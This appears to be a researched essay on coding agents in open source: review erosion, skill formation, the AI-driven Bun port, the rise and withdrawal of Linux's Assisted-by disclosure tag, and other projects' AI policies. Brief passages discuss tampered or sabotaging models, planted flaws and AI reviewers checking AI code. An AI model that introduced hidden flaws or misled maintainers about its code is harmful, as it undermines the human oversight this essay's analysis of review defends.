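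In this theory, the effect of coding agents on software depends largely on how a team reviews their work. Agents produce more code to review, so people read each change less closely. They then learn less about the code, which makes them worse at reviewing the next change. Polished code also makes reviewers less careful, though suspicion of AI code can counteract this.

The theory is useful for deciding what to measure, but it doesn't establish that any of this happens. People with strong opinions write more posts, companies that sell review tools wrote some of the articles, and AI may have written others. The number of documents expressing a view is also a poor measure of how many reviewers hold it.

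### What reviewers do

Reviewers who say in a survey that they block uncertain AI-written changes may still approve one when twenty others are waiting. They may also overstate how strict they are because strictness is the respectable answer. The Saskatchewan team emailed nearly 3,900 people, and at most about 6% of them gave usable responses. Reviewers annoyed by AI submissions may have been especially keen to respond.

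The experimental evidence is less clear. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Singh and colleagues showed 385 developers small code revisions and varied whether the label credited a person or an AI. The label had no detectable effect on which revisions the developers accepted, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. In an experiment by Tang and colleagues with 28 participants, those who knew that AI had written the code checked it more in some ways. Neither experiment gave participants everything a maintainer would know about a real contributor. Still, reviewers who say they distrust AI code evidently won't necessarily catch its mistakes.

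GitHub records partly contradict the claim that oversight is eroding. Agarwal and colleagues found that over half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, much the same as for human pull requests. However, the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while the equivalent figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' changes get less independent review than people's if that developer is considered to be checking their own work, but more if the check counts as review.

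Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study by Yu and colleagues, who found that individual reviewers approved more of agents' changes over time and commented less. Both findings could be right, since projects may have begun to require that a person look at every change while each reviewer looks less carefully.

Reviewers might gradually stop checking agent-written changes closely because most of the changes are fine. Suppose one in 50 has a serious flaw. A reviewer who approves everything unread will be right 98% of the time, and may not learn about the other 2% for years. Reviewers might also comment less for harmless reasons, such as agents having improved or the reviewer having learned where a particular agent goes wrong. To test whether reviewers are becoming less careful, researchers could plant known flaws among ordinary changes, with the consent of project leaders, and measure whether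 reviewers catch fewer of them as the months pass.

### Newcomers and the simple work

Even careful review may not preserve a project's knowledge if nobody is learning to take over. New contributors usually begin with small fixes, which teach them how the code works and how the project makes decisions. An agent can make the same fixes in minutes. A kernel developer, in a discussion started by Corbet, said he had seen trivial patches with the Assisted-by tag and wondered why the contributor hadn't done the work and learned something.

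Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial to test how AI assistance affects learning. They gave 52 programmers 35 minutes for two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. Half had access to an AI chat assistant that could write the complete answers. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

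The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin call a 17% difference, though it is about 15% of the total. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, which is a large part of a reviewer's job, and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI got better at finding errors because they ran into more of them and had to fix them alone.

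How people used the assistant seemed to affect their quiz scores a lot. The four who only had it write the code averaged 39%. Two who had it write the code and then asked questions about that code averaged 86%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so those who were already better learners may just have asked better questions.

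The trial lasted about an hour and used GPT-4o, an old model that answered questions in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because people can use them with less thought, but they didn't test this. The trial also measured how well people learned something new, not whether experts forget what they know, so it is better evidence about newcomers than about experienced maintainers. It is still relevant to maintainers who have to review unfamiliar code.

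*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes similar results from other experiments, which repeatedly find that AI improves people's immediate work while their later unaided ability stays flat or falls, depending on how people use AI. The paper does not conclude that AI is eroding learning at scale. Workplace data on AI use mostly record what people produce and seldom what they learn.

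Projects have the same difficulty with newcomers. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website where nobody enforces limits on AI, and checked which of them qualified for supervised contests that forbid it. The results are consistent with the idea that supervised contests admit people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it to avoid practising. Both groups can submit equally good AI-assisted code to a project, so maintainers, who see only the code, may be unable to tell them apart.

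A mentor can learn more by talking to a newcomer than by only reading their code. Google Summer of Code brings newcomers into open source by having them work on projects with a mentor. *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026) argues that generative AI disrupts this route and that mentors now matter more.

Reviewers may also teach less. In the Saskatchewan survey, 27.7% of those who gave a substantive answer about communication described a more direct, less instructive tone with AI-written changes. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study of 294 projects by Afroz and colleagues, who estimated that the merge rate for one-time contributors was about 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Projects may have become less welcoming, or one-time contributors may have started sending worse code.

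### Contributors who relay a model's answers

Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, described a newcomer who sent a large set of machine-generated patches to fill gaps in the memory-management documentation. Reviewers asked some sharp questions and got no reply. In the past, Corbet wrote, someone who had produced that many pages would have cared enough to defend them. This is only one case. More than a third of the new kernel contributors in Corbet's earlier count also never appeared in another release, but they had written their first patch themselves and usually understood it.

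If a contributor does not reply to a reviewer, the maintainer can simply drop the patch. Contributors who relay a model's answers, as some did at Zig, are harder to deal with. Corbet had heard of this but had not knowingly experienced it. One person who replied to him had experienced it in another project, and another had received the kind of effusive apology that language models produce when corrected.

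Respondents to the Saskatchewan survey may therefore trust a professional response to feedback, the signal they rated most highly, too much. Rahman and colleagues argue that it is hard to respond well without understanding the change. That is true of a person working alone, but a good model can write the response. The reviewer's feedback then teaches the contributor little, and the model may not remember the conversation. A short video call would be harder to fake, but it would take maintainers' time and discourage some honest contributors.

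### The Bun port

When a person writes a patch and another reviews it, at least two people have usually understood it. If an agent writes the patch and the reviewer skims it, no one may have understood it. Losing a reviewer like Lorenzo Stoakes then does a project more damage, because fewer people are left who could explain the code. Rahman and colleagues call the resulting risk "understanding and ownership debt", though their survey did not measure it.

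The 2026 port of Bun is a test of how far one person can supervise AI-written code. Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and people download its command-line program over 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes converting 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many kinds of memory error. The conversion took 11 days and about $165,000 of AI use at list prices. Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic, which owns Bun.

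Sumner first spent about three hours working with Claude on a guide for translating Zig patterns into Rust. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude translated the other files, fixed the compiler errors and worked through the failing tests. At least two other copies checked each change for faults. They saw only the change, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it.

The finished port added 1,009,272 lines. To read them all in 11 days, Sumner would have had to read about one line a second without sleeping, and he doesn't claim to have read every line. He checked that the AI reviewers were catching differences between the old and new versions, and he read much of the code himself with the two side by side.

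He argues that the team can still maintain Bun because the port follows the old code closely: "Anyone who understands the original Zig code understands the mechanically translated Rust code." This is plausible for the overall design, but less so for the details. The port introduced 19 known regressions (new faults in features that used to work), and most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Claude put a necessary step inside a check that Zig runs in every build but Rust leaves out of the released version. Someone who knew the Zig code well could easily miss the mistake.

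The team fixed all 19 regressions, and version 1.4 also fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig version, so the port seems to have made Bun more reliable. The team was also unusually well placed to understand the new code, because it already knew the design and had a test suite with over a million checks. Nobody would start with that knowledge if an agent designed a new part of a kernel. A harder test for Bun would be whether someone other than Sumner could trace a serious failure in the Rust code without asking Claude.

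### Whether AI could spread knowledge instead

Maintainers' understanding of the code matters even if Claude is available to explain and fix it. Few programmers need to read the machine code that their compilers produce, because a compiler follows fixed rules that people can test. A coding model can misinterpret what its user wants, and it may repeat the mistake when maintainers ask it to explain the code. If someone has tampered with the model, a person who understands the code may be the only independent check.

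AI can also help people gain that understanding. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the participants who asked for explanations did much better than those who only asked for code. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described using AI to do work that had been beyond their reach. Developers also said they were learning new skills with AI and writing down knowledge they had never recorded, so that AI could follow it. These are self-reports from employees of a company that sells AI coding tools, and developers who feel able to do new work with AI may not be able to do it alone.

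Written guidance is easier to check. Sumner's translation guide records decisions that might otherwise have stayed in one engineer's head. The kernel's guides for AI reviewers could do the same for subsystems that only a few people know well, regardless of how accurate Sashiko is. Automated tests also preserve some knowledge, because they fail when a change breaks something that an earlier developer cared about. But they rarely record why that developer cared, which a maintainer needs to know when deciding whether to change the behaviour.

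These rules don't help if people don't read them. Corbet complained that contributors were ignoring the kernel's rules on AI because they didn't read the documentation, and that language models apparently didn't read it either.

The effect on understanding also depends on how much review a project had before. *The Maintainer's Dilemma*, an essay by the creator of the command-line library Cobra, describes review as an exchange in which the contributor and the reviewer both learn. But Cobra, which the GitHub and Kubernetes command-line tools use, had 118 open pull requests, and its creator had not properly reviewed any in months. While writing the essay, the creator found a vulnerability report that had been open since June 2025 in Afero, another of the creator's projects.

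AI did not immediately solve Cobra's shortage of reviewers. Cobra's creator let an agent called Jules work on two smaller projects and came back from a cruise to find more than 120 pull requests, which repeated about five changes. An AI reviewer could still help Cobra even if it taught maintainers very little, because changes there often get no review otherwise. Linux memory management has more to lose from relying on AI review, because experienced people still read its patches and newcomers can learn from their replies.

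## The Linux disclosure rule, from proposal to withdrawal

In 2026, the Linux documentation told contributors to add a line, the Assisted-by tag, to any patch that AI had helped them write. The tag was meant to show maintainers how a patch was written without their having to ask, which could help when they doubted that the contributor understood it. Nobody systematically checked whether contributors added the tag. By October, about one accepted patch in ten carried it, and senior maintainers decided to drop it.

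### The patch that started the argument

In June 2025, Sasha Levin gave a conference talk about using language models for kernel work (Corbet, 2025, *Supporting kernel development with large language models*). Levin had used a model to generate a kernel patch. This surprised several developers, including the maintainer who had accepted it (Corbet, 2025, *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*).

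Levin thought that Linux already accepted AI-generated patches on the same terms as any others, and that developers needed to decide what else to require. Gilbert (2025), in *[RFC PATCH] docs*, soon suggested a disclosure tag, Generated-by, that would also cover older tools such as Coccinelle. Levin first proposed using an existing tag, Co-developed-by. David Hildenbrand and Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested a new one, Assisted-by, and Levin, in *[PATCH v2 1/2] README*, adopted it that August.

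People wanted this information both to help reviewers decide how to approach a patch and to leave a permanent record. Kees Cook thought developers might one day need to find every patch a particular tool had created, Steve Rostedt wanted to look for patterns in the bugs a tool introduced, and Laurent Pinchart wanted to trace copyright problems.

Jakub Kicinski argued that the tools were "only relevant during the review" and that recording them permanently was "just free advertising". Ryabitsev thought the information belonged in the cover letter, an email that introduces a series of patches. Reviewers read the cover letter, but it doesn't normally become part of the code's recorded history.

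Vlastimil Babka called Levin's proposals premature, because they might suggest that Linux had officially accepted AI contributions before it had a policy. Cook thought a ban would be "not useful, realistic, nor enforceable". Mark Brown expected people to use AI regardless of the rules, and preferred to encourage them to be open about it.

Nobody settled how much AI help would require disclosure. Rostedt suggested requiring it if AI "creates any algorithm for you". That would exempt spelling corrections, but it is unclear whether it would cover a tool that completes a few lines of code.

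In November, Torvalds wrote that the rule should not treat AI as special. Contributors had used tools to generate patches for years, and he wanted them to say when they had done so and explain how.

### What maintainers agreed in Tokyo

The Maintainers Summit is an annual, invitation-only meeting of about 30 kernel developers. A few days before the December 2025 summit in Tokyo, Levin sent the mailing lists a summary of the debate. According to *Leading items* (2025), LWN's account of the meeting, he described four points of agreement:

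- A person is accountable for every patch, even if a language model helped create it.
- Linux does not welcome patches that a machine generated without human involvement.
- Maintainers may accept or reject machine-generated patches as they see fit.
- Contributors should disclose their use of tools in some way.

Levin then asked whether everyone regarded language models as just more tools. Rostedt worried that a court might rule against a model years after Linux had accepted its code, leaving developers with a lot of code to replace. Greg Kroah-Hartman answered that the sign-off, which certifies the right to submit a patch, should cover the legal side. Ted Ts'o said that people could already submit code their employers had not approved, and that this had almost never caused trouble. Jiri Kosina replied that AI made code so easy to create that the problem could grow.

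Few of the developers had much experience writing code with AI. When Christian Brauner asked who did so, about four people raised their hands. Torvalds called any problems with AI-written kernel code purely hypothetical and was more interested in AI review. Jens Axboe said he had given three people a five-line patch with a known bug, a reversed condition. All three missed it, but an AI reviewer found it.

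Torvalds said disclosure needed no tag and contributors could describe their tools in the changelog, the explanation stored with each change. He wanted to encourage disclosure without hard rules about its form, and see what worked. Ts'o pointed out that some people might lie. Dan Williams thought a rule would still make clear that the project valued transparency.

Levin hoped language models would disclose their own involvement, and said they would if the documentation included an instruction to do so. He offered to write an instruction for them to add the tag, but did not plan to enforce it.

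### The text in Linux 7.0

Levin posted the new document, *AI Coding Assistants*, later that month in *[PATCH v2] docs*. It shipped with Linux 7.0 in April 2026, as It's FOSS reported in *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The document prohibited AI agents from adding a sign-off and made the human submitter responsible for the whole patch.

The document also said that contributions should carry an Assisted-by tag naming the AI tool, the model version and any specialised analysis tools, but not basic tools such as compilers and editors. The example was `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse`, where coccinelle and sparse are analysis tools.

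In January, Lorenzo Stoakes had asked for wording aimed at AI slop. According to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), Torvalds replied that documentation would never solve that problem, because people who send slop don't label it.

The rule was confusing at first, even for contributors who wanted to follow it. In March, Bart Van Assche reported that the project's own script for checking patches flagged the new tag. The main guide to submitting patches didn't mention the requirement until Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] docs*, added a short section at the end of the month, hoping more people would see it.

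The new section was firmer than Levin's plan in Tokyo. It said contributors "need to acknowledge" any advanced coding tool, and that their work might be harder to get accepted if they didn't. But it left any penalty to individual maintainers, and few of them were asking about AI.

### The July dispute over naming models

On 1 July 2026, Brauner proposed replacing the tool and model names in the tag with "LLM" (large language model). He complained that the kernel's history had become like free advertising for AI companies, and asked what anyone gained from so much detail. He would have preferred to end disclosure requirements altogether.

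Corbet recalled two reasons for naming models. If a court ruled against a model, or if it turned out to be prone to a particular kind of security flaw, developers could find the patches it had helped write. He would not guess whether either use would ever matter.

The security reason seems stronger, because it also covers a model that someone has tampered with. If the history named the model, maintainers would have at least a partial list of patches to recheck, instead of having to recheck every patch tagged only "LLM". But Ts'o pointed out that naming the model wasn't always possible, because some developers were using unreleased products whose names might not be public.

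The next day, Jeff Layton proposed deleting the requirement. He repeated the complaint about advertising, and added that many people didn't follow the rule and that it wasn't clear why Linux was collecting the information. Kroah-Hartman replied that they should get people to follow it. He didn't care about the names, and said contributors could make one up. He only wanted to know when someone had used a language model, so that he could review the patch accordingly.

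Krzysztof Kozlowski argued that the tag caused prejudice against good patches. He trusted or distrusted the person, whatever tools they used, and a tag on a reasonable patch only made him suspicious. He expected all the slop to arrive untagged. The Saskatchewan survey somewhat supports his worry about prejudice, since reviewers reported much less initial trust in AI-written code.

Babka considered the rule impossible to enforce. If a contributor denied using AI, a maintainer could point to many signs of it but had no definite proof. The rule therefore penalised people who admitted using AI, and Babka thought they would obviously stop disclosing it.

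Pinchart answered that hiding AI use also had a downside, because kernel development depends on trust and maintainers would demand more from a contributor who had deceived them, or reject the patches outright. He hoped that most people who knew about the rule would follow it anyway. He added that if AI saved as much work as its supporters claimed, they could accept a small penalty during review.

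Pinchart's penalty works only if maintainers catch people often enough. Suppose disclosure adds an hour of answering questions, and being caught hiding AI use means spending 20 hours rebuilding trust. A selfish contributor would then disclose only if the chance of being caught were above 5%. That threshold is fairly low, but a maintainer who suspected AI use still had to be willing to confront the contributor.

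Stoakes had told one contributor that there was overwhelming evidence of AI slop and that they would have to rebuild trust. Other developers disagreed, and a long, draining argument followed. He found the tag useful because it let him bring up AI use without accusing anyone. He also thought an explicit requirement made it easier to object when people hid their AI use. He summed up his case to Kozlowski as "Some information > no information." This is fair as long as reviewers don't treat a missing tag as evidence that someone wrote the patch without AI.

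On 22 July, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated Brauner's shorter tag. Several developers, including Stoakes and Layton, approved it, but Corbet was nervous about applying it because he didn't think setting such policies was his role. He also said that at least one maintainer was removing Assisted-by tags before applying patches, and asked whether the shorter version would be enough to stop this.

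In reply, Ryabitsev described a tag that listed what the model had done, such as design, code generation or tests. That list would probably help a reviewer more than the model's name would, because an AI-written test needs different attention from an AI-written change to memory management.

### One patch in ten

The share of tagged changes rose. In April, 105 of the more than 12,000 changes waiting for the next release, less than 1%, carried the tag. In July, Corbet counted 706 tagged changes in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5%. By the seventh test version of Linux 7.3, LWN counted 1,884 out of 18,533, or 10.2%, excluding commits that only recorded merges.

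These counts can't distinguish contributors who became more open about using AI from those who used it more. They also omit tags that maintainers removed and patches they rejected, so more contributors may have disclosed AI use than the counts suggest.

AI use was probably much more common than the tag. At the next Maintainers Summit, in Prague on 8 October 2026, Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics code, guessed that about 90% of contributors used language models. At the previous summit, ten months earlier, about four people had raised their hands to say they did. Airlie's figure isn't directly comparable with the 10%, because it refers to people rather than patches. A contributor might use AI to understand unfamiliar code and then write the patch without it.

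A reviewer could infer little from a missing tag even if AI use were well below Airlie's guess. Suppose half of all patches had AI help, 10% of all patches carried the tag, and every tag was accurate. Then 40 of every 90 untagged patches would be AI-assisted, so a reviewer who saw no tag should lower the chance of AI help only from 50% to about 44%. If contributors had tagged 80% of the AI-assisted patches, a missing tag would have lowered it to about 17%.

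According to Linux Stans, some contributors had never read the rule, and others kept quiet, partly because they feared a backlash. Torvalds thought many people were ashamed to admit using AI, and worried that a mandatory tag might scare them away from it. The tools don't seem to have complied on their own either, though Levin had hoped they would. The current Linux kernel documentation includes an instruction for AI assistants that look for bugs to read the whole process documentation first, and not to rely on parts they find by keyword search.

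The low rate is good evidence against relying on a written rule that nobody enforces. It is weaker evidence against voluntary disclosure in general, because Linux gave contributors little reason to disclose. Those who did risked extra suspicion for no obvious benefit, and at least one maintainer deleted their tags. Contributors might have been more honest if maintainers had routinely asked what AI had done and treated the answer as ordinary information.

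### The decision in Prague

Corbet told the summit, as he had told the mailing list in July, that Linux should either enforce the requirement or drop it. Brauner said the tag was pointless by then, while Shuah Khan still found it useful. Thomas Gleixner half-jokingly suggested a "Not-assisted-by" tag, and Arnd Bergmann said such a tag would help him decide whom to spend time helping. But contributors could easily add it falsely, and some would have a reason to if it got them more help.

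The summit agreed to drop the Assisted-by tag. Maintainers still wanted to know how people had created their patches, but agreed that the changelog didn't need to record it. One suggestion was to use the cover letter instead, according to LWN's report, quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). Ryabitsev had suggested this in the summer of 2025.

A note in the cover letter gives reviewers what they need, but it is less useful to someone investigating a problem years later. Even if the letter survives in a public mailing-list archive, the investigator would have to find it and match it to the right changes. Ryabitsev's 2025 proposal included an optional standard footer that would have made such notes easier to search.

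Levin posted a patch to remove the requirement the next day. Kroah-Hartman, who had defended the tag in July, now supported its removal, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Pinchart objected that Linux still needed clear expectations about AI use, even if some contributors ignored them.

Torvalds sarcastically told Pinchart to stop using compilers, write his patches in assembler, a language close to the machine's own instructions, and write his commit messages without a text editor. He rejected "stupid rules that say 'you can't use tools for X'" and expected people to do their best and understand what they were doing, whatever tools they used.

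This is a good argument against banning AI, but Pinchart had asked for clear expectations and a way to disclose AI use. Torvalds himself had written in November 2025 that contributors should say when a tool had helped with a patch. Someone can regard AI as an ordinary tool and still want contributors to disclose its use.

The comparison with compilers also has a weakness. Reviewers read the source code a contributor wrote rather than the compiler's output, but when an agent writes the patch, they are reading the agent's output.

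AI tools also differ from compilers in cost, since free compilers are widely available. LWN reported that Torvalds ended his own AI sessions with a cleanup that took a couple of hours to run, more than a free account would allow. When LWN's reporter asked whether this might exclude bright newcomers, Torvalds answered that the project only wanted serious developers, and that being serious included having access to enough resources.

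In Tokyo, LWN's reporter had also warned against depending on proprietary AI, recalling that kernel developers had abruptly lost access to BitKeeper, a proprietary tool, 20 years earlier. Torvalds had called this a "non-argument", because losing the AI tools would just put developers back where they were before. His reply was more convincing when few developers wrote code with AI. By the Prague summit, he had revised an old kernel patch with a model and no longer wanted to work without one. He later posted his first AI-assisted kernel patch, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Linus Torvalds posts his first AI-assisted patch to the Linux kernel*.

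### Tracing faults and copyright

Some critics thought the project was giving up information it might need. LPAR wrote sarcastically that the obvious benefit of removing the tag was that nobody could readily tell whether AI had introduced a terrible defect.

The tag wouldn't have helped much with this. If half of the patches had AI help and 10% of all patches carried the tag, a search for tags would have found only a fifth of the AI-assisted patches. A saboteur would also have had no reason to add the tag.

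In July, Kozlowski had asked what developers would do with the tags if a court ruled against a model, and whether they would really go through the history and revert the commits. For a security problem, they could start by rechecking the tagged patches, which is much less work with AI reviewers. A copyright ruling would be harder to handle, because even correct code might have to be removed, and later changes might depend on it.

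LPAR also argued that removing the tag could make Linux's licence, the GPL, unenforceable in the United States. The GPL requires anyone who distributes a modified version of Linux to share its source code, and enforcing that requirement depends on copyright. AI output can't be copyrighted in the United States, and the Copyright Office asks applicants to identify the human-written parts of a mixed work. LPAR concluded that if nobody could tell which parts of Linux were AI-generated, nobody could claim copyright in it.

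This goes too far, because the guidance LPAR quotes lets people claim copyright in their own contributions, and Linux contains decades of code that people wrote before these tools existed. The tag also wouldn't have identified the human-written parts, because it applied to a whole patch rather than to individual lines. A more plausible worry is that a company could copy a new, mostly AI-written part of the kernel and claim that nobody owns it. Better records might help resolve that dispute, though LPAR acknowledges that the law is unsettled.

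### What is still in force

On 15 October, Posch reported that Linux had dropped the requirement. Linuxiac pointed out a day later that the patch had support from several prominent maintainers but was not yet merged. It has since been merged, and by 5 November the published version of *AI Coding Assistants* no longer had a section on attribution.

The Linux project may still ask contributors for disclosure. Pinchart noted in July that the project clearly asked contributors, in a separate document on tool-generated content, to disclose their use of code-generation tools. Linuxiac reported that the October proposal would leave that document unchanged. However, contributors no longer have a standard format for disclosure.

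AI agents still may not add a sign-off, and the person who signs a patch must still review it and take responsibility for all of it.

A maintainer can therefore question the signer about a patch without first proving that AI wrote it. In the 2025 debate, Al Viro said that every patch, whatever its origin, needs somebody "able to handle active questioning". A contributor can evade such questioning for a while by pasting in a model's answers, but maintainers can still refuse that person's next patch.

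## Rules in other projects: bans, disclosure and closed contribution

Like Linux, most other projects with written rules accept AI-written code on conditions. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026, *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*) searched the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub and found AI policies in 245, about one in eight. They added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations and classified all 281 by hand.

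Of these policies, 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI in code contributions and 14.9% forbade it. About two-thirds required a lot of human involvement, such as reviewing and testing the code. Nearly half (48.8%) required disclosure, and 43.4% made the contributor accountable. These figures leave out projects without a written policy, whose maintainers may still reject AI-written code.

### Bans and the reasons for them

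Projects ban AI-written code for different reasons, and the reason affects what might persuade them to lift the ban.

Gentoo, a Linux distribution, was among the first projects to adopt a ban. Górny (2024), in *AI policy approved*, announced that its council had voted unanimously on 14 April 2024 to forbid any content created with the help of AI language tools. According to heise's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code*, Górny objected on grounds of copyright, quality and ethics. He thought skilled people could use language models well but did not trust every contributor to do so. Better code would not resolve his ethical objections, which included wasted energy, lost jobs and spam. The council could reconsider if someone made the case for a tool without these problems. NetBSD, an operating system, adopted a similar rule the following month. It presumed that AI-generated code was tainted and required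 written approval from its core team before anyone could add it.

**QEMU** is a program that imitates a computer's hardware, and many companies use it to run virtual machines. Its developers banned AI-generated code in June 2025 for the narrower reason that they doubted contributors could honestly sign off on it. A model can reproduce someone else's code without attribution, so the contributor cannot know whose licence applies. Daniel Berrangé wrote in *docs: define policy forbidding use of AI code generators* (2025) that it was "best to start strict and safe, then relax."

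QEMU did relax its policy on AI-generated contributions. Paolo Bonzini proposed the change in May 2026 in *docs/devel: relax policy on AI-generated contributions* (2026). He pointed out that projects accepting AI-assisted work had not run into serious legal trouble, and that the software company Red Hat had judged the risk acceptable. But accidental copying was still possible, so he wanted to allow AI only where developers could easily remove the code later. This covered tests, documentation, mechanical edits and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Anything else needed a maintainer's agreement in advance.

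Peter Maydell thought that exception shouldn't let one maintainer waive the limit. A maintainer can reasonably agree to do extra review, he argued, but copied code puts the whole project at risk. He was also uneasy about AI-written documentation. Code at least has to compile and pass tests, but only human readers check documentation, which should record what the developers intended. Michael Tsirkin replied that AI was very helpful to people who weren't native English speakers.

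OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил ограниченный приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026) reports that QEMU replaced its ban with limited permission in early December 2026. Contributors must mark AI-assisted work with an "AI-used-for" line, and QEMU has postponed a decision on large changes. A size limit makes copied code easier to remove but does little against sabotage, since the flawed fixes that the Minnesota researchers sent to Linux were all under five lines.

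Zig has one of the strictest bans. Its *Code of Conduct* forbids contributors to use language models for writing code or prose, finding bugs, translating, correcting spelling, or brainstorming if they then share the results. They also may not paraphrase a model's output or discuss using one in the project's spaces. Zig bans these uses mainly because it wants to train people. Cro considers it irrational to bet on people who use AI, because Zig has more contributors than it can coach and most of the AI-based work it received was poor. He therefore thinks critics miss the point when they object that maintainers can't tell whether AI wrote a patch. He expects the policy to change as the project learns more.

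The ban was still in force in September 2026. In an interview covered by InfoQ's *Andrew Kelley Interview* (2026), Zig's creator said that automated submissions lower code quality and weaken the social ties between contributors. Better models could fix the quality problem, but accepting their submissions would still not give Zig another trained contributor.

The training argument is less convincing as a reason to ban AI for finding bugs. A report of a serious flaw is useful even if the person who sent it never returns, as with the PHP flaws. Zig's ban can also keep out improvements. Bun's developers made their own version of the Zig compiler four times faster at compiling Bun, and said they didn't plan to offer the change to Zig because of the ban. Zig may not have lost much in this case, since a Zig developer explained why the project wouldn't have accepted the change anyway.

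Some projects are loosening their rules on AI contributions while others are tightening them. Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026) reports that Libreboot, which makes the software that starts a computer, dropped its total ban in November. It now tries to reduce AI-generated contributions but allows exceptions. That autumn, a contributor to the mapping program QGIS proposed a strict ban (nyalldawson, in *Add QEP428*). Hora and colleagues recorded the search engine Meilisearch as requiring disclosure. By 11 November, however, the catalogue Open Source Says No listed it among 22 projects with bans, because it had a rule against AI-generated content from outsiders.

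### What contributors must disclose, understand and answer for

LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, asks contributors to add an Assisted-by line when AI helped. According to Treude and Baltes, LLVM also bans agents that act in the project's spaces "without human approval". Fedora, a Linux distribution, adopted a policy in October 2025 that makes contributors responsible for their whole contribution and requires them to disclose when a significant part comes unchanged from an AI tool.

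Rust has stricter conditions for its main repository. Nelson (2026) explains in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* that five of the project's teams adopted the policy, which is not an official position on AI and doesn't apply everywhere in Rust. Contributors must disclose AI-generated changes, and the changes must be "Pre-arranged, noncritical, high-quality, well-tested, and well-reviewed", as quoted by Treude and Baltes. If a pull request breaks these rules, reviewers may close it without asking questions.

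Nelson's reasons were that polished work no longer shows effort or understanding, that reviewers were already short of time, and that people were wasting it by pasting text to and from a model. Requiring agreement in advance saves reviewers time, because they can turn down an idea before anyone sends them the code. Keeping AI-generated changes out of critical code also limits the damage from an undetected flaw, whether or not someone planted it.

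Disclosure rules vary so much that a contributor who follows one project's rule may break another's. Apache Kafka, which moves data between programs, accepts a line crediting an AI tool as co-author. Requests, a Python library for fetching web pages, tells contributors to remove such lines and take full ownership of the code. In its May proposal, QEMU asked what contributors had used AI for, but not which model they had used. Hora and colleagues found that projects' policies more often called for a description of the AI use than for the tool's name, which seems sensible because the description is more useful to a reviewer.

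*To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026), a study of 67 projects, describes disclosure as a way to help reviewers decide what to expect from a contribution. It saves maintainers from finding out how someone produced the work, but contributors have to report more and may worry about unequal treatment. Developers of the Haskell compiler argued about disclosure in July. Moritz (2026) asked a critic of AI whether AI-assisted work would still be unacceptable if the contributor disclosed the AI use, understood the work and took responsibility for it. If so, he wrote, disclosure would mark work that the project did not fully accept, rather than just record where code came from.

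Deno, which runs JavaScript programs, promises not to penalize contributors for using AI, but says it will reject pull requests suspected of undisclosed AI use. This gives people a reason to disclose AI use, though it could also penalize someone whose own writing looks machine-made.

Understanding code usually means being able to explain it and answer questions about it. Many projects that allow AI-written code still want a person to explain it. Hora and colleagues found that 27.8% of policies forbade AI in communication, such as comments and replies to reviewers, while 13.9% permitted it. QEMU's new rules require people to write their own messages but let them use AI to correct the grammar. Zig forbids that too, but lets people post in their native language and leaves readers to translate. Nelson, by contrast, counts translation among the uses of AI that respected Rust's community.

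Accountability is harder to enforce after a project has merged the code. In *Rethinking the AI-Tool Use Policy for the agentic era*, a forum discussion about the programming language Mojo, one outside contributor said that volunteers are responsible for a feature until it is merged, and "after that we are off the hook". Maintainers have to fix any later problems, though volunteers can choose to help.

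The Mojo contributors also disagreed about whether writing code by hand helps. One had used AI to add functions for capitalising text, without knowing about an old discussion of why this was difficult in other alphabets. He argued that writing them himself would have taken an hour instead of five minutes and ended in the same rejection. Another replied that anyone writing the functions by hand would first have looked at the existing ones for upper and lower case and discovered the difficulty. An agent could make that search too if told to, but the person would learn less from it.

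### The GNOME dispute

In November 2026, an attempt to set a default rule at GNOME, which makes a Linux desktop, led one of the project's developers to take a break. Emmanuele Bassi describes what happened in his 2026 blog post *Exit Music for a Film*.

Bassi had written an AI policy earlier that year for GTK, the toolkit that GNOME programs use to draw windows and buttons. He says GNOME projects kept receiving careless AI-generated reports and code, while developers repeated the same arguments in chat rooms without deciding anything. On 19 November, he posted a request for comments on a default policy modelled on Rust's. It would have banned language models in public contributions but allowed private use. Any GNOME project could have replaced it with its own policy.

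Bassi expected objections and planned to collect the procedural ones and revise the text after the weekend, but two comments changed his mind. In one, the acting executive director of the GNOME Foundation wrote that Bassi should first have consulted the community, especially the advisory board, whose members might move their resources to other projects. Bassi answers that GNOME consults its community through requests for comments, and that the board only advises. The other comment was a complaint that the proposal had divided the community and come too early, though Bassi says the community had already been divided for a year.

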